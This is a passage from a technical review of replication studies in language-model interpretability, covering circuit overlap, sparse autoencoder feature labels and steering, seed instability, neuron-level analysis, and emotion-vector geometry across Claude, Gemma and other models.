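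Lindsey and colleagues also report that cross-layer transcoders capture more of the computation than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, although the gap is not dramatic. Per-layer transcoders are therefore a reasonable choice on one GPU, as long as the replicator uses the same kind in every model.

Judging whether two graphs match is still largely a matter of opinion. Hanna and Ameisen say the multi-step reasoning circuit in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to Claude's, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features, so researchers could at least apply the same rules to both models. So far it has covered one model and 15 reference graphs, and it ignores where each feature sits in the model.

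### Why shared components can mislead

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives a strong reason for caution about replacing such judgements with a number, such as the share of components that two circuits have in common. The study covers five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. It tests whether each circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur from one example of a task to the next, and specific, meaning that removing the circuit hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

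For consistency, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the top 10% of components, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they computed

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is how many percentage points of accuracy task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is removed. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without each of the other five, the gap is 2.

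| Unit | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are thus very consistent, but removing the addition circuit hurts performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur between examples. A second method of finding circuits gave the same contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

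The main reason is that the larger units are used across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The search method also had a surprisingly large effect on which components were found. Two methods applied to the same task in the same model produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while one method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56.

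Li and Subramani compared tasks and methods and did not measure overlap between models, but their results imply that measuring it requires a baseline. If the IOI circuit in Llama resembles the IOI circuit in Qwen no more than it resembles Qwen's addition circuit, the similarity is not specific to IOI. It is safer to compare functions, as in the four-family study of in-context learning, by specifying a role, finding the components that fill it in each model, and checking that removing them damages the task more than removing random components or the circuit of an unrelated task.

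*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) gives a misleading statistic for the "structural similarity" of circuits across model families, which it reports as 52 to 82%. This figure should not be used as evidence that circuits transfer. The 82% comes from comparing two sizes of Llama, which belong to the same family, and the scores for pairs from different families run from 38 to 73%. The paper matches features between models by how strongly their activations correlate, but gives no score for mismatched tasks or random matches, so readers can't tell how much similarity would arise by chance. Its circuits also leave out attention heads, which perform most of the known computation in IOI.

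## Replicating sparse autoencoder features and feature steering

A circuit made of features is only as reliable as those features, and much of the confidence in SAE features comes from one study of a proprietary model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million dictionary entries. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, code errors and sycophantic praise, and many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. They concluded that SAEs produce interpretable features in large models and that clamping those features steers the model, as in the grocery-store example.

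Steering is also Anthropic's main check on the labels, which are based only on the text that activates a feature. If clamping a "coffee" feature makes the model talk about coffee, the label becomes more credible. If it doesn't, either the label is wrong or the steering method failed, and it can be hard to tell which.

### A coffee feature in Llama

Ronge and colleagues looked for comparable features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs, one for each of the 32 layers, with 32,768 entries per SAE and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They wanted a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one, with a clear meaning and an ordinary activation pattern, and chose feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

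The basic results held. The feature was active on coffee words in an English passage and in its German and Japanese translations, though it missed a few terms such as "portafilter". Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences for each level of Anthropic's four-point relevance scale, from vacuum energy to cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose with each level. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence that clearly called for it. Features for regret, hypothetical phrasing and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

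Other features did not.

| Label (shortened) | Layer | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | Also active on "coffin"; it seems to track the letters "coff" |
| The word "Morocco" | 18 | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | Also active on photographic exposure |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | Inactive on "coffee" alone, active on "cup of poison" |
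| Climate change and its impacts | 15 | Active on more than 96% of all tokens |

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five sets activated their own feature more than the other four features. Across all layers, more than 150 labels mention coffee. Three features share the exact label "references to coffee" but differ in when they are active and in what steering with them does.

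### Layer, strength and context

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues formed this impression over many trials but did not have the resources to measure it systematically.

The steering strength needed varied by feature. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. A tennis feature changed this to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, hot tea followed by coffee at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. Some features had no visible effect below 10. A replicator who uses one coefficient for every feature will therefore record some failures because the steering was too weak and others because it was strong enough to damage the output.

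An earlier Anthropic study tested 29 features and found that steering coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that this does not show that steering worked, because a feature with no effect would also leave the score unchanged.

The effect of steering a feature also depends on context. Suppressing the "exposure to hazards" feature removed protective glasses from advice about chemistry experiments, which fits the label, but it also removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about camera settings. A safety team that used the feature to control talk of hazards would also change photography advice.

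Some of these results are less informative than they look because each example is a single 70-token continuation, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed seed. The switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis, since any small perturbation might have switched the model to another popular sport. Sampling several continuations per setting, and also steering with a random direction of the same length, would help settle this.

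Ronge and colleagues also describe their intervention in two ways that are not equivalent. In the main text, the coefficient $c$ multiplies the feature's current activation $z$. In the appendix, it multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$, which the software presumably adds to the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$:

$$z \rightarrow z + cz \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{d}$$

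Only the formula on the right could introduce coffee at a token where the feature is inactive, because the one on the left leaves an inactive feature at zero however large $c$ is. Anthropic's factor of 5 multiplied the feature's maximum activation, so a factor of 5 represents different steering strengths in Claude and Llama. Replicators can avoid this confusion by reporting the norm of the added vector relative to that of the residual stream.

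### Whether the model or the SAE is at fault

Anthropic could fairly object that this tested Llama Scope as much as Llama. Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many entries and was trained on an assistant model, whereas Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on the base version of Llama. Size matters because features split as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million entries, two with 4 million and eleven with 34 million. A dictionary of 32,768 entries may be too small to have separate laboratory and camera features. The "coff" feature is a particularly weak counterexample, because it comes from layer 29 of 32 and Anthropic studied only the middle of Claude.

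A larger dictionary might not solve every problem, though. Feature splitting produces more features with nearly the same meaning, which could make the five coffee features harder to tell apart. The objection also applies to the successes, since the well-behaved coffee feature came from the same small SAE. A failure in Llama counts against the findings in Claude only if the weak universality that Ronge and colleagues assume holds across SAEs as well as models.

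A replicator could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same tests on a small and a large SAE for the same layer of the same model. Gemma Scope provides SAEs in several sizes for this comparison. If bad labels are much rarer with the larger SAE, the problem came largely from the small SAE.

That comparison needs a failure rate, which Ronge and colleagues do not give. They complain that published SAE results tend to showcase the best features, but their own examples are also selected, and they say these aren't representative. The examples therefore can't be used to estimate whether 5% or 50% of Llama Scope's labels are wrong. Testing 200 randomly drawn features would estimate the rate to within about 7 percentage points.

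Choosing features by their effects might also give better results than choosing them by their activations. Templeton and colleagues found that a gradient-based estimate of a feature's effect on Claude's output predicted what happened when they switched the feature off much better than the feature's activation did. Researchers who choose steering features by searching a list of activation-based labels are using the weaker predictor.

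### How to match features

The difference between SAEs would matter less if any two good ones found the same features. Checking this requires a way to match them. For two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, the simplest measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if feature $i$ in one SAE and feature $j$ in the other write in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}$$

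The alternative is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the two features' activations over all tokens. This measures whether the features are active at the same time, while decoder similarity compares their output directions.

The rule for pairing features can change the similarity score between two SAEs a lot. Suppose SAE A has features for coffee and espresso, while SAE B has features for coffee and tennis. A's features have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B's coffee feature, and both have a similarity of 0.1 with its tennis feature. If each of A's features is paired with its nearest neighbour, both are paired with coffee and the average is 0.85. If every feature can be used only once, the best average is 0.5. Brzozowski and Chung use nearest neighbours, while Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use one-to-one pairs and then compute activation correlations for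 the same pairs, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

Decoder similarity can't be used directly to compare features between models, because their residual streams usually differ in width, and even at equal width the axes have no shared meaning. Activation correlation still works if the researcher runs both models on the same text and aligns their tokens, but it shows only that two features activate on the same inputs. To show that they also have the same effect, the researcher would have to steer with both.

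Outsiders can't compute either measure for Claude because they have neither its SAE nor its activations, so Ronge and colleagues could compare only labels, examples and steering effects. Their multilingual coffee feature suggests that Llama and Claude have some features of the same kind, but this is modest evidence for universality, since almost any model that has learned about coffee from multilingual text might have a similar feature.

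### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that even SAEs trained on the same model, with the same data and settings, can learn substantially different dictionaries if their random seeds differ. Choi and colleagues point out that some features may therefore be products of the SAE's training run and carry little information about the model.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Choi and colleagues generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen. Each activation had 768 numbers and combined about 60 of the directions. They trained SAEs on a million examples and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

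| True directions | Standard SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The scores are average cosine similarities for one-to-one pairs. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of its strongest features for each input. Its score of 0.18 is little better than chance, since the best match for any given direction among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.14. Yet this SAE reproduced 40% of the variation in its inputs, so an SAE can reconstruct its inputs moderately well while finding almost none of the right features. Every direction was equally common in these tests. Recovery got worse when a few directions were common and most were rare, as concepts in real text tend to be.

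Part of the trouble comes from the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature activations in a single step. When Choi and colleagues kept the directions of the best standard SAE fixed and solved for the activations separately for each input, the correlation with the true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, solves for the activations this way throughout training. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE.

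Brzozowski and Chung instead blame a mismatch between a feature's encoder vector, which detects the concept, and its decoder vector, which writes it. Ordinary training does not force the two to agree. In the SAEs they examined, the inner product of these vectors clustered around 0 and 1. Features near 1 tended to reappear in a second SAE (a correlation of 0.65), while those near 0 looked like artefacts. Fixing the product at 1 during training made dictionaries more similar across seeds. Anyone with a downloaded SAE can compute the product from its weights in moments, so it is a convenient first screen. It predicts interpretability less well (a correlation of 0.32).

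Agreement between seeds is a useful proxy for accuracy. In the artificial data, its correlation with recovery of the truth was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. It can still mislead if the runs are not independent, because two runs that begin in the same place may agree without either being right. Archetypal SAEs had seemed unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to a shared starting point.

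### The ceiling on cross-model comparisons

Disagreement between seeds limits how much agreement anyone can expect between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two SAEs trained on Llama share half of their features, and that the same is true of two SAEs trained on Gemma. A researcher then compares one Llama SAE with one Gemma SAE and finds that 45% of the features match. This looks like evidence that the models differ on most concepts. But if each Gemma SAE finds a given feature of Gemma's with probability 0.5, a Gemma that had every one of Llama's features would produce a match of only 50%. The result is what we would expect if Gemma had 90% of them:

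$$0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

If the unmatched half of each dictionary is noise from training, the ceiling is still about 50%, because noise in one model is unlikely to match anything in the other. This calculation is rough because some real features are easier to find than others. A common concept will probably appear in most runs and a rare one in few, so it is best to measure the ceiling separately for common and rare concepts.

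The same reasoning applies to one missing feature. If an SAE has a 0.5 probability of missing a real feature, its absence from a single Gemma SAE is very weak evidence that Gemma lacks it. The probability that three SAEs with different seeds all miss it is one in eight, assuming the misses are independent. A comparison of one SAE per model, which is what most people can run, cannot show whether a difference comes from the models, Llama and Gemma, or from the two SAE training runs.

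### How far to trust SAE benchmarks

Replicators usually look at benchmark scores when choosing an SAE. Chanin tested the standard suite, SAEBench, by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so any variation in a benchmark's scores is noise. If a benchmark's five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single-run scores on it must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

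| Benchmark setting | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains classifiers for several related categories, removes the features that matter most for one, and checks that the others still work. In spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then removes the gender features and measures how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which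 would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either benchmark. This weakens the part of Brzozowski and Chung's case for their method that relies on spurious correlation removal, but not their results on stability.

The other benchmarks can distinguish very different SAEs but often fail to distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each, and only 7 of 34 metrics separated them convincingly. Four of those 7 measure reconstruction. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable benchmark was sae-probes, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify text. It uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in ordinary sparse probing.

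Even a reliable score would not show that the features reflect what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs are among the methods that can give plausible explanations of untrained networks.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In late 2026, several researchers argued for studying MLP neurons directly instead of using SAEs. The field had turned to SAEs largely because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers would then have to separate those concepts before they could interpret the network. If the hypothesis is wrong, neurons have a great advantage for replication because everyone who downloads a model gets the same ones, whereas SAE features depend on the dictionary size, training text and seed.

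*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The essay splits each neuron into two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that expand to detect related patterns. One began by detecting "iy", then expanded to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

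In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation of them could undo after the neuron was removed.

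The 95% is the less impressive result because random text is an easy comparison. The label "references to coffee" would probably score well on it too, since few random passages mention coffins. A harder test would use near misses, such as the ones that exposed Llama Scope's bad labels. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it depends on what the neuron does in the model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ran tests on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the model in which Ronge and colleagues found many unreliable labels. They address three standard objections to interpreting neurons: that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of one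 fixed vector. For instance, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active never mentions the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The first objection is still partly right, because the "John" neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap answer that its contribution is still easy to read. However, they read contributions with the Jacobian lens, which expresses them as single tokens, and a shared token can make two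 different uses look more alike than they are.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

The most detailed criticism concerns scale. Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose with model size in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

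| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model Goodfire used also has an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% they reported for the chosen experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

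A complete explanation looks remote even if individual neurons are readable, because 286,000 parts per token are far too many to follow. Li and Subramani found that few of the same neurons recur between examples of one task, which adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

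Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the residual stream stores features in superposition, but that doing the same in the MLPs would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons may be readable while directions in the residual stream still overlap, and SAEs would remain useful for the residual stream.

Studying neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features avoids the differences between dictionaries, but the models themselves still differ. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, as heads are, so someone looking for Llama's "John" neuron in Gemma would still have to match it by when it is active and what it adds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks that at least some of Goodfire's work should carry over to proprietary models, but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows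 whether the methods suit their unpublished architectures.

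## Replicating the geometry of emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion vectors are concept directions, so researchers can find them without using a sparse autoencoder or choosing neurons. This makes them one of the easier findings in a proprietary model for outsiders to check. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic claimed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors for 171 emotions have a geometry much like the one psychologists use for human emotions, and that adding those vectors to the model's activations changes what it prefers and does. Several replications have since tested the geometry in open-weight models, including one that used a single GPU and changed almost nothing except the model. Far fewer have tested the effect on behaviour.

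### How Anthropic found the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion that the story never names. Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, which gives 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in total. The researchers then ran the stories through Claude, recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The raw vector $\mathbf{u}_e$ for an emotion $e$ is the average over its own stories minus the average over all 171 emotions.

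Topics tend to cancel because every emotion has the same ones, but the raw vectors still responded to other things unrelated to emotion. To remove these, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept enough neutral components $\mathbf{p}_k$ to explain half the variance in the dialogues and subtracted them from each emotion vector:

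$$\mathbf{v}_e = \mathbf{u}_e - \sum_k (\mathbf{u}_e \cdot \mathbf{p}_k)\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

Suppose the raw vector is (5, 0, 2) and the only neutral component is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their dot product is 3, and subtracting three times the component leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), which is at right angles to the neutral component.

In a second PCA, on the 171 cleaned vectors, the first component runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence) and the second from calm to excited ones (arousal). To check this interpretation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the components with ratings that the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. An emotion's position on the first component correlated at 0.81 with its rated pleasantness, and its position on the second correlated at 0.66 with its rated arousal. The emotions also fell into ten intuitive families, such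 as fear and anger, and the geometry stayed much the same across the middle and late layers.

### Changing only the model

Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026) repeats this on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so Hollowell had the same version of Claude write 205,200 new stories from the original prompt and list of topics. Hollowell read a sample of 300, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. Hollowell kept every setting that Anthropic had disclosed and used layer 31 of 46 for the main analysis. The project took about 30 GPU-hours, mostly on one H100.

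| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and rated valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The gap in valence is weak evidence of a difference between the models. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for Gemma's correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. Both of Gemma's correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings produced one as high.

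The emotion families also recurred in Gemma. Hollowell compared groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The clustering method starts from random points, so its groupings of Gemma's vectors vary between runs. These groupings scored an average of 0.69 against each other and 0.66 against Claude's published grouping, so they match Claude's nearly as well as they match each other.

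Results on ordinary text were more mixed. Hollowell ran Gemma over 47,274 documents, and in the passages with the strongest activations, emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91). But for 90 of the 171 vectors, the single strongest token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Eight of the ten joy vectors peaked on the same digit, part of a placeholder for a person's name. A replicator who looked only at the top tokens would probably think many of the vectors were unrelated to emotion, although the surrounding passages were usually about emotion.

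One test that failed used twelve short scenarios from Sofroniew and colleagues, each implying an emotion. In Gemma, the highest-scoring vector was wrong for all twelve. After subtracting each vector's average score, Hollowell found the right emotion among the top 15 for every scenario, but did not count this as a success because the change came after the failure.

### Why arousal did not count

Arousal came closer to Claude's figure than valence did, but Hollowell does not class it as replicated. To qualify, an axis had to match the original result and also stay on the same component when the set of emotions or the layer changed. Valence stayed, but arousal moved off the second component when Hollowell fitted the PCA to only the 45 rated emotions. It also moved off in two thirds of random sets of 27 emotions, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues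 (2026), who used 27 emotions, found no single arousal component in Llama and Qwen models.

The choice of layer mattered just as much. The second component's correlation with arousal was −0.41 at layer 26, 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38, and it changed sign several times in earlier layers. If Hollowell had analysed a slightly earlier layer, the result would have looked like a clear failure.

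Gemma does represent arousal, however. At layer 26, the second and third components together predicted the arousal ratings with a correlation of 0.71. At layer 31, these two components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, and when two components are this close, a small change in the data can mix them or swap their order. Only the narrower claim that arousal is reliably the second axis failed to replicate.

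Claude might also fail Hollowell's stability criterion, which Sofroniew and colleagues did not apply. They say that arousal in Claude occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. Hollowell set no numerical thresholds in advance, so another replicator could reasonably have called the arousal result a partial success.

### How much of the geometry comes from the words

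Before its first layer runs, a transformer looks up each token's fixed vector in its embedding table. Hollowell averaged these vectors over each story and built emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way, without running the model. Since the averages ignore word order and context, they reflect only which words the stories contain.

| Measure in Gemma 2 27B base | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
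|---|---|---|
| First component and rated valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and rated arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Agreement with layer 31 on all pairs of emotions | 0.88 | 1 |

Much of the geometry is therefore present before Gemma computes anything. Stories about being afraid and being scared presumably share words for trembling and racing hearts, which alone would put the two vectors close together. This weakens the replication as evidence that Claude and Gemma compute emotions in similar ways. Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so similar vocabulary could account for some of the agreement.

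The layers considerably strengthen the valence correlation and produce nearly all of the arousal correlation. The arousal result is less stable, but it is better evidence of computation inside the model. Anyone repeating the study on another model should include this baseline, which needs only the embedding table and no GPU.

### Six sizes and versions of Gemma 2

In October 2026, Hollowell ran the same stories through all six Gemma 2 models. The table gives the first component's share of the variance and the correlations with human ratings, at two-thirds of each model's depth.

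| Model | First component | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |

All six models have a strong valence axis and a weaker arousal axis. At every size, instruction tuning raised the valence correlation (by 0.06 on average) and lowered the arousal correlation (by 0.08 on average). Both changes are smaller than 0.15, the smallest difference Hollowell had decided in advance to count. That limit is stricter than necessary because it treats the two correlations being compared as independent, though both use the same 45 emotions, so it's safer to say that tuning changed the geometry little than that it had no effect.

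The first component explained less of the variance in larger models, the opposite of what Hollowell had predicted. Larger models spread the emotions over more directions, but a simple classifier could tell the emotions apart about equally well at every size. Hollowell also used the unembedding matrix to rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each emotion vector promotes it. In the four smaller models, the typical emotion's own word was already among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens at the first layer, but in both 27-billion-parameter models it got there only at layer 23, halfway through. This could be due to the difference in training method that affects all size comparisons in this family.

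Almost all of the apparent increase in the arousal correlation with base model size, from 0.499 to 0.668, depends on how the layer number is rounded. Two-thirds of the smallest model's 26 layers is 17.33, which was rounded down to layer 17. At layer 18, that model's correlation is 0.656.

Hollowell also tested whether one model's emotion vectors predict another's. For each pair of models, Hollowell fitted a rotation and a change of scale to four-fifths of the emotions and used them to predict the rest. Across all fifteen pairs, all but one prediction was closest to the correct emotion among the 171. The same procedure worked just as reliably on the embedding tables, which makes this result less impressive. When the two models read stories about different topics, a baseline that used only the words in the stories, with no fitted map, still found the right emotion about 88% of the time.

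### Who wrote the stories

Hollowell's results all come from stories that Claude wrote. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) varied the stories' author by having two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then ran both sets of stories through both models. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, taken from their layer-by-layer results, and the valence correlation at two-thirds depth, the position Anthropic used.

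| Model tested | Author of the stories | Highest valence | Valence at two-thirds depth | Highest arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Changing which model wrote the stories hardly affected peak valence but roughly doubled arousal in both models. Both Gemma and Apertus did better with Gemma's stories, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that each model responds best to its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal, but did not analyse the text. With nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, an unusual phrase or plot could also affect a vector substantially.

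The column for two-thirds depth shows that copying a setting exactly can produce a false failure. In Gemma 4 E4B, valence peaks by layer 16 of 42 and then nearly vanishes from the first component. A replicator who tested only layer 28, at two-thirds depth, would have reported no valence axis. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed much less, so valence may have moved to another component. Picking the best of 31 or 40 layers creates the opposite problem, because the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high.

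*Gemotions*, an informal replication on the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, used 171,000 stories written by yet another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. *Gemotions* reports that the first component tracked valence at all eleven layers tested and explained 32 to 39% of the variance. The second separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from peaceful and nostalgic ones, which isn't quite arousal. So far, valence has replicated with every model used to write the stories, but arousal has not. The studies also differed in the model tested, the number of stories and the ratings, and only the comparison by van der Ben and colleagues held the tested model fixed. Hollowell proposes filling this gap by running a full set of stories written by another model through Gemma 2 27B.

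The result is similar when images are used as well as text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that accept both, using three sets of stories, two sets of face photographs and two sets of synthetic images. The similarities between emotions correlated at a median of 0.95 across models given the same material, and at a median of 0.66 within the same model given different material. Much of the strongest change comes from one of the two photograph sets, so the size of the gap may be particular to this selection. Still, two teams that test different models on different material can easily mistake the effect of the material for a difference between models.

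### Twelve small models, one procedure

Jeong applied the same procedure to base and tuned versions of six small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each model the same short passages about 21 emotions, recorded the activation at the last token, and compared the models using the rank correlation from the precision test. Correlations between the tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Mistral and two generations of Llama ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. For each of these models, the correlation between the base and tuned versions was at least 0.92.

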